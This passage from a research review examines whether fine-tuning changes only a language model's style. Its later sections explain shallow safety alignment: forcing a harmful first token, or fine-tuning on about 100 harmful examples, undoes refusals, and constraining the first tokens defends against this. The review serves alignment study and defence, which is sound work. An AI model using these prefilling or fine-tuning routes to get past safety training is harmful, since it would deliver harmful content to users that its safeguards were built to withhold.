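The same results also show that words with no content can change an answer. "Step by step" contains no information about apples, but a model that has written it will probably write the steps. The benchmark scores may exaggerate the effect somewhat. For mathematics, the researchers took the last number in a response as its answer, but base models often continue into a new question after they finish, so the last number may belong to the wrong question. The small model also decided when to stop, so some of the improvement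 may have come from stopping in time. Stopping in time can't explain the apple problem, where the base model's answer was wrong before it continued.

### A token's kind and its effect

Lin and colleagues sorted shifted tokens by kind, which is how someone would describe a word if they saw it on a list, for example that "So" is a connecting word. A token's kind stays much the same wherever it occurs. Its effect is the difference it makes to the rest of the text when it appears at a particular position instead of the likely alternative, which depends on the context and on the model that writes the continuation.

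Researchers disagree about which tokens are stylistic. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating worked solutions. The tokens that reinforcement learning shifted included "But" and "So", which they class as logical. Lin and colleagues had classed "However", which means much the same as "But", as stylistic.

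As in *The Imitation Game*, Huan and colleagues found that changing more tokens helped less. On one word problem, 390 tokens changed rank after imitation and only 15 after reinforcement learning. That is a single example, but the average changes in rank and the KL divergence were also larger after imitation, and Meng and colleagues likewise found more widespread changes after supervised fine-tuning. Average mathematics scores rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with imitation and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On tasks that needed little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions, imitation cut the average from 45.7% to 21.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%.

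A list of shifted words also doesn't show how much the change depends on context. Meng and colleagues found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions where the base model's and the RL-trained model's distributions diverged greatly. Yet at most other occurrences of "the", the two distributions were almost the same.

When the researchers put base-model tokens into the RL-trained model's responses, most of the substitutes were plausible, and many meant the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced. Accuracy still fell to the base model's level as the swaps accumulated. The researchers conclude that two tokens a reader would treat as interchangeable can lead a model to different solutions. This undermines any attempt to identify harmless changes by reading the two tokens side by side, including the judgement that most of the tokens shifted in chat models are only style.

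The effect of writing "Wait" depends on where it appears. In one correct solution from Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the mixed model added 404 and 405, wrote "Wait" and checked whether it had counted anything twice. The RL-trained model used the word an average of 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at section headings that followed a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. When they instead inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's top five candidates, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

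Conspicuous words like these were also a small minority of the changes. The researchers examined 38 correct mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 swaps, 74.7% replaced one ordinary content word with another, often as a paraphrase. Numbers made up 2.2%, and opening words, pause words and a prefix used in rechecking together made up 2.6%. The researchers did not measure how much each category contributed to the correct answers.

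The kind of token is still somewhat useful as a guide, however. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a reasoning model of 8 billion. Words to do with planning made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of the positions where the models disagreed most, so they were overrepresented there but still a minority. When the larger model supplied about 8% of the tokens, the small base model outperformed a reasoning model of its own size. Fine-tuning alone can't explain this gain, because the model supplying the tokens was also much larger.

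### Changes inside the model

Token comparisons capture only a model's output. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, examines internal activity. They studied 33 models, some their own and some from other researchers, fine-tuned on narrow subjects such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the differences in activation at each of the first five tokens.

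These averages showed the subject of the fine-tuning. For one model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into the words "stocks", "investments" and "high". An AI agent given these results and allowed five prompts per pair of models identified the broad subject for 30 of the 33 pairs. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

A model can therefore carry traces of its training even while processing unrelated text. Minder and colleagues did not compare base ranks on that text, so the study doesn't show that a token count would have missed the change. The finding also seems specific to narrow training. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat assistants left few or no traces, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data removed most of the traces that narrow training otherwise left.

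### Selecting among existing abilities

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can reasonably reply that the tokens that changed the outcome in the swapping experiments were mostly already likely under the base model. At the positions where Meng and colleagues found a large divergence, the RL-trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. In Akgül and colleagues' comparison, the preferred token at changed positions ranked between second and third on average.

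Akgül and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning selects among solutions that the base model can already produce. To test this, they built a training method without reinforcement learning that takes a few hundred of the base model's solutions, finds the positions where the model was uncertain, and raises the probability of tokens that led to correct answers. The method matched or exceeded models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics tests, using tens of problems and minutes on a single graphics processor. A gain that requires so little training probably doesn't come from learning much new mathematics.

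A high rank at every step is limited evidence that the base model could write the whole text. Three candidates at each of 20 positions allow about 3.5 billion texts, and the base model may be very unlikely to write most of them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by giving each model 256 tries at each AIME problem. The base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%. Training had roughly doubled the chance of success on a single try, but it did not increase the number of problems solved in 256 tries. This supports the selection view, at least for that model. Meng and colleagues caution, however, that the rare tokens which training raises from a very low probability may still matter. DAPO produced more of these tokens than SimpleRL did, and it also had the larger gain.

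All of this supports the hypothesis's claim that abilities come from pretraining, but not its further claim that fine-tuning changes only style. DAPO raises the Qwen base model's chance of answering an AIME question correctly in one attempt from about 8% to almost 45%, whether or not the model already had the ability.

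## How much of fine-tuning can restyling alone reproduce?

If fine-tuning changed only a model's style, a base model given the right style in some other way should perform as well as an aligned one. Researchers have tested this by prompting base models and by retraining only the last step of a model's computation. They restrict what can change and then measure what the model can do, so they don't have to sort tokens into stylistic and substantive ones. The result still depends on whether the restriction lets through anything besides style.

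### Restyling with a prompt

Lin and colleagues drew on their token comparison to design URIAL, a fixed prompt that goes before every query to a base model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It consists of a system prompt and three example queries with replies, 1,011 tokens in total. The researchers wrote the replies in ChatGPT's style. A typical reply restates the question in a friendly tone, gives a numbered list with details and ends with a short summary.

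GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated replies to the 1,000 prompts used in the token comparison. The table gives the average rating over six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Official aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

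With examples in an ordinary style and no system prompt, Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.18, so the restyling and the system prompt account for most of the gain. But URIAL supplies more than style, because its system prompt allows the model to decline controversial requests and one of its three example replies politely refuses to help hurt someone. Llama-2-7b's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with this three-example prompt, and to 4.97 with eight examples.

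*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap on a harder test, MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up and scores each reply out of 10. With URIAL, the base versions of Llama-2-70b and the first Mistral-7b, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, scored nearly as well as their aligned versions, but most newer base models scored well below theirs. Base GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first question and 5.04 on the follow-up, while aligned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Part of the gap on follow-ups arises because URIAL's examples don't include any. Adding some raised base Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the aligned version's 7.73.

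Zhao and colleagues also found that the prompt contributes less to URIAL's results than it seemed to. URIAL's software always picks the most probable token and penalises repetition. With those settings and no examples, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first question, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The sampling method greatly affected the base model's score but hardly changed the aligned model's. They infer that fine-tuning reshapes the probabilities so that even random sampling produces good text.

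### Recovering the aligned model's replies

High ratings don't show that a prompted base model writes what the aligned model would have written. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the replies themselves, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. They reduced each reply to its set of distinct word stems and computed

similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

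which is the number of stems that two replies share, divided by the number that appear in either.

On 50 open-ended questions, two Llama-2-chat replies to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34. With the best prompt, the base model's replies had an average similarity of 0.33 to Llama-2-chat's. On 434 contested yes-or-no questions, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31. Lake and colleagues conclude that the aligned model's behaviour can be recovered from the base model without fine-tuning.

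However, the comparison favours the base model in two ways. The researchers counted only the most similar of its five attempts, whereas 0.34 is an average over pairs of aligned replies. The best prompts also included hints about the target reply, such as a summary of it by GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can write such a reply when given a rough idea of what to include. The choice of that content might still come from fine-tuning.

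Another result from the same paper suggests that it does affect the choice. On the contested questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model was much more likely to present both sides. Lake and colleagues found that the chat model's longer replies covered most of the useful information spread across several of the base model's replies. This could happen without any added knowledge, but a user who asks only once would learn something different from each model.

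### Retraining only the final layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance by location in the model. A language model's stack of layers combines information from different tokens into a list of numbers, hₜ, at each position t. A final linear layer multiplies hₜ by a matrix, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. This final layer receives information about earlier tokens only through hₜ. Chen and colleagues therefore define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changing this layer alone.

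They kept the base model's inner layers frozen and added an adjustment ΔW to its final layer. The adjusted model's next-token distribution is

Pₜ = softmax((W + ΔW) hₜ)

They gave this model and the aligned model the same text and chose the ΔW that minimised

Σₜ D(Pₜᵃˡⁱᵍⁿᵉᵈ ‖ Pₜ)

where D is the KL divergence and the sum covers all the tokens in the training replies. The adjusted model thus learns to imitate the aligned model's probabilities. The training questions came from the same four collections as the test questions: GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems), AdvBench (harmful requests), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ToxiGen (prompts that may draw toxic text). The table shows results for Llama-2-7b on three of them.

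| Model | Harmful replies (AdvBench) | Correct answers (GSM8K) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with URIAL | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with new final layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Aligned model (Llama-2-chat) | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The new layer reproduced all of the aligned model's safety gain on this test and about 53% of its arithmetic gain. In the 13-billion-parameter version, harmful replies fell from 80% to 0% and arithmetic accuracy rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, compared with 32.4% for the aligned model. The layer worked less well on Mistral, where harmful replies fell from 92% to 12% and it reproduced only a quarter of the arithmetic gain.

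The 0% safety result comes from a narrow test. It used 100 plain requests, and the layer had learned from the aligned model's replies to 421 questions from the same collection, less a few held back for validation. Nobody disguised a request or supplied the start of a reply, so the result cannot show robustness under attack. The tests also didn't check whether the layer would wrongly refuse harmless requests that resemble those in AdvBench, although its arithmetic score shows that it did not refuse everything.

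Within those limits, refusal can be removed from a model and largely restored by an added layer. Chen and colleagues removed Llama-2-chat's safety behaviour by further fine-tuning, which raised the rate of harmful replies from 0 to 96%. They then attached a variant of the new layer that works from the model's token scores, and the rate fell to 8%. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test dropped by only one percentage point.

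The new layer brought the KL divergence from the aligned model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of a reply. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap that remained later in the reply to deeper knowledge, such as the ability to reason and integrate context.

### Does a final layer change only style?

One of their examples makes it hard to draw the line there. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new final layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The aligned model gave the correct total, $694.

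Chen and colleagues treat the wrong sum as a failure of reasoning that restyling could not fix. But the base model had not multiplied by the quantities at all, a worse failure that the new layer had already fixed. Freezing the inner layers limits where training changes the model, but those layers still process every new token, so the effects of training can spread through the whole solution.

The adjustment also covers about 131 million numbers in Llama-2-7b, whose final layer has a row of 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens. That is enough to store a great deal about which tokens, including substantive ones, should follow which internal states.

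The experiment also shows only what a new final layer can do, and fine-tuning may have done something different. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for the layers where fine-tuning had its effect. One task was to judge whether negated statements about cities and countries were true. The base models OLMo 2 and Apertus did this poorly, and Apertus tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. Yet a linear classifier could identify the correct answer from either model's internal activations without error. Supervised fine-tuning largely corrected both models' answers.

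Laubrock then built hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. A hybrid with its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one still judged the statements well, but the improvement disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model. Fine-tuning had therefore made the decisive change mostly between layers 9 and 16, far from the output. A new final layer might have achieved something similar instead, since a linear classifier could find the answer.

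When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers less accurate on average, although classifiers could still separate the texts well. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis with respect to how the text is represented. However, post-training has changed more than a model's tone if the model now gives a different answer about whether a statement is true.

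### Style levels off before reasoning does

An earlier objection concerned the number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets of increasing size, up to 10,000 examples. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, a model would need 32 times as many examples to double its score. The exponent varied with the model and the task, but the researchers found the same general pattern in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer.

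GPT-4o sorted a Llama 3 model's wrong answers by type of error, which separated style from reasoning. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for mathematics. That continued improvement is hard to explain if fine-tuning only activates a style, which should take only a handful of examples.

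Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's reply better in 84.4% of cases and the maths version's in 0.24%. On multi-step questions, though, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with accuracy. The maths result is still a reason for caution about URIAL's ratings, which came from similar judges.

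The researchers also challenged the hypothesis's claim about knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. They then fine-tuned two models on these events, the base model and a version already trained in multi-step reasoning. On questions that required combining a new fact with another one, the base model scored 37% and the reasoning-trained version scored 55%. Fine-tuning had added facts and improved the model's ability to use them.

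However, steady improvement does not prove that the examples taught the model a new ability, because fine-tuning may gradually draw out one it already had. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which may do this inefficiently.

### Measuring the length of the adaptation

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle such disputes by counting bits. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

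C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A second quantity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that may also use a pretrained model with weights θ. Their version of the hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the first quantity is large and the second is small. For example, a program that solves maths problems from scratch would presumably have to be very long, but one that can call a language model may need only a short prompt.

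In practice, the researchers measure a program's length by counting the Python script and any prompt, training examples or adapter (a small set of trained weights added to the model) it includes, but not standard software libraries. Prompts gave the shortest useful programs, small training sets did best at medium lengths, and adapters gave the longest programs. Program length thus provides one scale for comparing evidence about prompts, examples and weights, which had seemed to concern different things.

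They also use the target score to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. With a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph in a standard image collection, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reached 78.4% on GSM8K. Even their largest programs did not do substantially better. A good score can therefore require little information while the last few points require far more, so accuracy can rise with more data without contradicting this form of the hypothesis.

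They reply to Chen and colleagues that the final layer is an arbitrary place to draw the boundary. When they retrained only that layer in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the resulting programs were long and performed poorly on GSM8K compared with the alternatives. They see no reason to count knowledge as already present only if a linear layer can extract it.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), shows that a very small adjustment can still act across a model's layers. They trained 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and used fixed random matrices to spread their effect through the model. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. Chen and colleagues' adjustment changes only one layer,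 though it has millions of times as many numbers.

The training method also mattered. In a separate GSM8K experiment that trained only 13 parameters, Morris and colleagues reached 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that imitation forces a model to store irrelevant details of the examples, whereas a reward picks out what matters for a correct answer. However, the model had already been instruction-tuned, so the 13 parameters account for only part of the change from a base model. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives two starting scores for the model on GSM8K, 76% and 88.2%.

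Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. A pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. The researchers conclude that post-training lets a model reach strong performance with a much shorter program. But Olmo 3's developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which could account for some of the effect.

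Under this definition, finding a short program supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't refute it, because nobody can compute the shortest program. Researchers can only report the shortest one they have found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to set a length below which an adaptation is superficial, and they don't count the effort of finding the program. Their adapter for mathematics could be small, but they trained it on 395,000 examples.

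### The same behaviour under four definitions

"Superficial" has therefore variously meant that a few examples, a prompt, a change to the final layer, or a short program is enough. The same behaviour can be superficial under one of these definitions but not under another.

| A change is superficial if this is enough | Refusing plain harmful requests | Solving grade-school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
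| A few examples | Not with LIMA's 1,000: 84% of replies were harmful | No: accuracy keeps rising with more data |
| A prompt | Mostly: 7% of replies were harmful | Hardly: 3.7% rose to 4.9% |
| A new final layer | Yes: no harmful replies | About half of the gain |
| A short program | Mostly: URIAL's prompt takes under 2 kilobytes | Yes, for scores of 70% or more |

The refusal figures and the maths figures in the second and third rows come from Chen and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-7b. The other maths entries are for newer models, so some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. But much of it comes from the definitions. For example, fine-tuning on arithmetic that changes the middle layers with an update of a few hundred bytes would be deep under Chen and colleagues' definition and superficial under Vergara-Browne and colleagues'.

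None of the four definitions accounts for how much the change matters to the user. A system prompt telling a model to refuse every request would be only a few words long, but it would make the model useless.

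## Why does safety training change mainly the first few tokens?

In Chen and colleagues' tests, a prompt or a new final layer reproduced refusals much more fully than it did arithmetic. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, and that the rest of the refusal follows from those tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

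### What a refusal phrase does to a base model

The researchers tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only replies with the worst score as harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For the aligned version of Gemma, an open model from Google, 96.7% of replies began with "I am unable".

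To test the effect of such an opening on its own, the researchers started a base model's reply with it and let the model write the rest.

| Fixed opening | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, the base models gave about as few harmful replies as the aligned models did without a fixed opening (0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma). In ordinary text, people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfil it, and a base model can learn this pattern in pretraining. However, the scores only measure whether replies were harmful, so a base model that rambled after its apology would also have counted as safe.

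Qi and colleagues then looked for the positions where the aligned and base models differ. They gave both models the harmful requests, paired with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. At each token of the answer, they computed the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

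The replies in Lin and colleagues' comparison were written by the aligned model and included refusals that the base model could continue. The harmful answers contain no refusals, so the low divergence at later tokens means that the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model does once a harmful answer has begun.

The later divergence is low but not zero. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B with HEx-PHI requests, and the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 at later positions.

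### A harmful reply with probability zero

A simple calculation from Qi and colleagues shows how a model can look perfectly safe after a change to one token. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful reply with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. The probability of the reply is the product of two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Suppose training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is then 0, so the model never writes this reply by itself, and a test that lets it answer freely won't reveal the problem. But because the second factor is still 1, the model always completes the harmful reply if h₁ comes from another source.

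Real models are less extreme, but the same reasoning applies. If the probability of producing the first token of a harmful reply is 0.001, and the probability of completing the reply from there is 0.5, the model writes the harmful reply once in 2,000 attempts. When the first token is already in place, it completes the reply in half of its attempts. With deeper alignment, the probability of continuing would stay low however much of the harmful reply was already there.

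### Causes in the examples and the rewards

Qi and colleagues suggest one cause for each main stage of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the people who write refusals put them at the start of the response. Beginning a harmful answer and then breaking off to refuse would be unnatural, so the training data contain almost no examples of it.

In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on rewards for replies it writes itself. Once it has learned to refuse immediately, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. If one reply in 1,000 starts harmfully, a run with 10,000 replies to harmful requests contains about ten from which the model could learn to stop after a harmful opening.

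The paper has some support for the first cause, because further training on refusals that follow a harmful opening raised the divergence at later tokens. It does not test the second cause. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found a related pattern in preference data, where the signal that distinguishes the preferred response is often concentrated in its early tokens.

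### Small gradients where the model is already confident

These causes explain why a model does not learn to stop a harmful reply it has begun, but not why the later tokens of an ordinary refusal change so little, even though supervised fine-tuning trains the model on all of them. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) analyze the gradient to find out why. The gradient determines the size and direction of each update to the model's weights.

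In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a reply, the push is 0.95. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is only 0.01. Training therefore pushes much harder on the start of the refusal than on the words that soon follow.

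Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε:

P_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

They call this autoregressive consistency and assume that it holds for both refusals and harmful replies. It limits how strongly the next-token probabilities at late positions respond to a small change in the weights:

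‖∇P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ)‖ < C√(2ε)

C is an upper limit on how strongly the model's token scores respond to changes in its weights. The bound is about 0.14C when ε = 0.01 and 0.014C when ε = 0.0001. The researchers show that late tokens then contribute little to the gradient, both in supervised fine-tuning and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate scoring model. They also show that this remains true over many training steps, so the late predictions stay close to the base model's.

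The measured probabilities fit the assumption only loosely. The researchers tested the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound equals C and is uninformative, because C holds for any next-token distribution.

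Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a "soft" version of their assumption. They point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. The average might also combine many nearly certain tokens with a few open choices, in which case the gradient would be tiny at most late positions but substantial at some. The data therefore support the claim that the gradient shrinks after the opening, but they don't establish that later predictions must stay almost unchanged. The theorem also requires a learning rate low enough to limit the total change in the weights, and that limit partly accounts for its conclusion.

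Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers to undo its safety training, and measured the loss and gradient at each token position. Both were much larger over the first few tokens than later, as one would expect if the aligned model assigns low probability to the opening of a harmful answer but can easily predict the rest. After six training steps, the share of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

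### Position or decision?

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for training that minimises

λ × (expected harm) + D(P ‖ P_base)

where λ sets the weight on avoiding harm and D is the KL divergence from the base model. Let Hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Young proves that position t contributes to the gradient of expected harm only through the covariance between Hₜ and the direction in which the weights would have to move to make each possible token more likely. If all the possible next tokens lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position receives no training signal. Young calls the point after which this is always true the harm horizon.

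For example, suppose that half of a model's replies open with a refusal and are harmless, while the other half open by complying and are all harmful. With harm scored as 0 or 1, the variance in harm is 0.25, and the opening accounts for all of it. Later tokens don't affect the harm, so training has nothing to adjust there. Now suppose that a fifth of the complying replies change course and end harmlessly. The variance is then 0.24, with 0.16 due to the opening and 0.08 to later tokens. In Young's analysis, the KL divergence that training produces at each position is at most roughly proportional to that position's share of the variance. Training therefore gives a model some signal to change course after complying only if the model already does so sometimes.

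This result assumes that training can adjust each position separately, but a real model uses the same weights at every position. Young shows that weight changes made to adjust the opening also affect later positions, where their effects have no systematic relation to harm. Young predicts that late in a harmful reply, an aligned model will differ somewhat from its base model but be hardly more likely to refuse, though the paper does not test this. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), which presents an earlier theory, treats refusal as a state that a safe model never leaves and asks how deep in the reply safety training must reach. As Young notes, this theory does not explain why training stops short of that depth.

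Bach and colleagues had earlier proposed an explanation based on token position. They argue that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes little beyond its own term, and its signal weakens along a longer chain of dependencies. On this account, safety training starts to change the whole reply but does not finish changing the later part.

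However, if position alone weakened the signal, every kind of fine-tuning should fade in the same way, but Li and colleagues' reasoning model still often disagreed with a small base model far into its replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) provides a more direct comparison by training a model to write an assessment first, then a token that commits it to a decision, and then the reply. The models with and without this safety training diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision token, and less afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. This suggests that safety training mainly changes the tokens where the model decides whether to comply, which in an ordinary chat model are at the start of the reply.

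Bach and colleagues' own experiment nevertheless shows that training has some useful effect after the opening. At every step of writing, they penalised "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. This exaggerates the changes training made. When a reply began with four tokens of a harmful answer, the penalty cut harmful completions from 47.5% to 0.2%. If the later changes had no relation to harm, exaggerating them should not have helped. The aligned model therefore still seems to favour safe replies after a harmful opening, though too weakly to prevent harmful completions without the penalty. But the fifth token is still early, and the result might not hold a hundred tokens in.

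Most of the base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful, so sorting them by kind would not reveal a link to safety. But the penalty acts on many tokens at once, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

### Holding the first five tokens in place

If refusals depend on the opening, then protecting the opening should preserve them during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that resists change more strongly at some positions than at others. With P for the model in training and P_aligned for the original aligned model, it minimises

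Σₜ −(2/βₜ) × log σ( βₜ × log[ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ( −βₜ × log[ P(yₜ | …) / P_aligned(yₜ | …) ] )

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the model raises the probability of a training token above its original value, the weight falls. Once that probability has grown tenfold, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2, which nearly stops further change, but still 0.89 with β = 0.1, which hardly affects it.

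The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint does not limit changes to the model at the very start of training. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the maths scores, the researchers fine-tuned the model separately on GSM8K's maths problems to test whether it could still learn a useful task.

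| Fine-tuning method | Harmful replies after training on 100 harmful examples | Accuracy after training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 89.4% | 41.6% |
| First five tokens constrained, no warm-up | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| First five tokens constrained, with warm-up | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Weak constraint on all tokens (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
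| Medium constraint on all tokens (β = 0.5) | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| Strong constraint on all tokens (β = 2) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Constraining the first five tokens to stay near their original distribution kept harmful replies at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The weak constraint alone did almost nothing, so the improvement depended on the stronger constraint on the first five tokens. Warm-up alone didn't help either, but removing it from the constrained training raised harmful replies to 29.1%. A strong constraint on every token was safest but prevented the model from learning mathematics.

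In these tests, the model wrote its replies from the first token. The constraint was weak after the fifth token, so training could still make the model more willing to continue a harmful answer, but the model rarely began one. The experiment shows that keeping the opening intact is enough to preserve refusals under these conditions, but not that safety training affected only the opening. To test that, one would also want a run that constrains every token except the first five, which the comparison does not include.

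*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the same idea to particular words instead of positions. It uses a set of harmful questions to find the 50 tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most in confidence, then constrains those "safety tokens" during later fine-tuning.

### Stylistic words that decide the reply

Refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", which Lin and colleagues classed as stylistic, can add very little to a count of shifted tokens. The refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long. If training had shifted only its first five tokens, just 1.5% of the tokens would count as shifted. Yet a phrase of about that length cut the Llama base model's rate of harmful replies from more than two-thirds to about one in 50.

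The wording of the refusal also matters. "I apologize" mostly expresses manner, and about 14% of the base models' replies were still harmful with it. Adding "but I cannot", which commits the writer to declining, reduced this to 1–2%.

The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make it start one. This changes more than style, because whether a reply starts with a refusal largely determines whether the user receives the harmful content. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, also concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment does not show that post-training affects only style.

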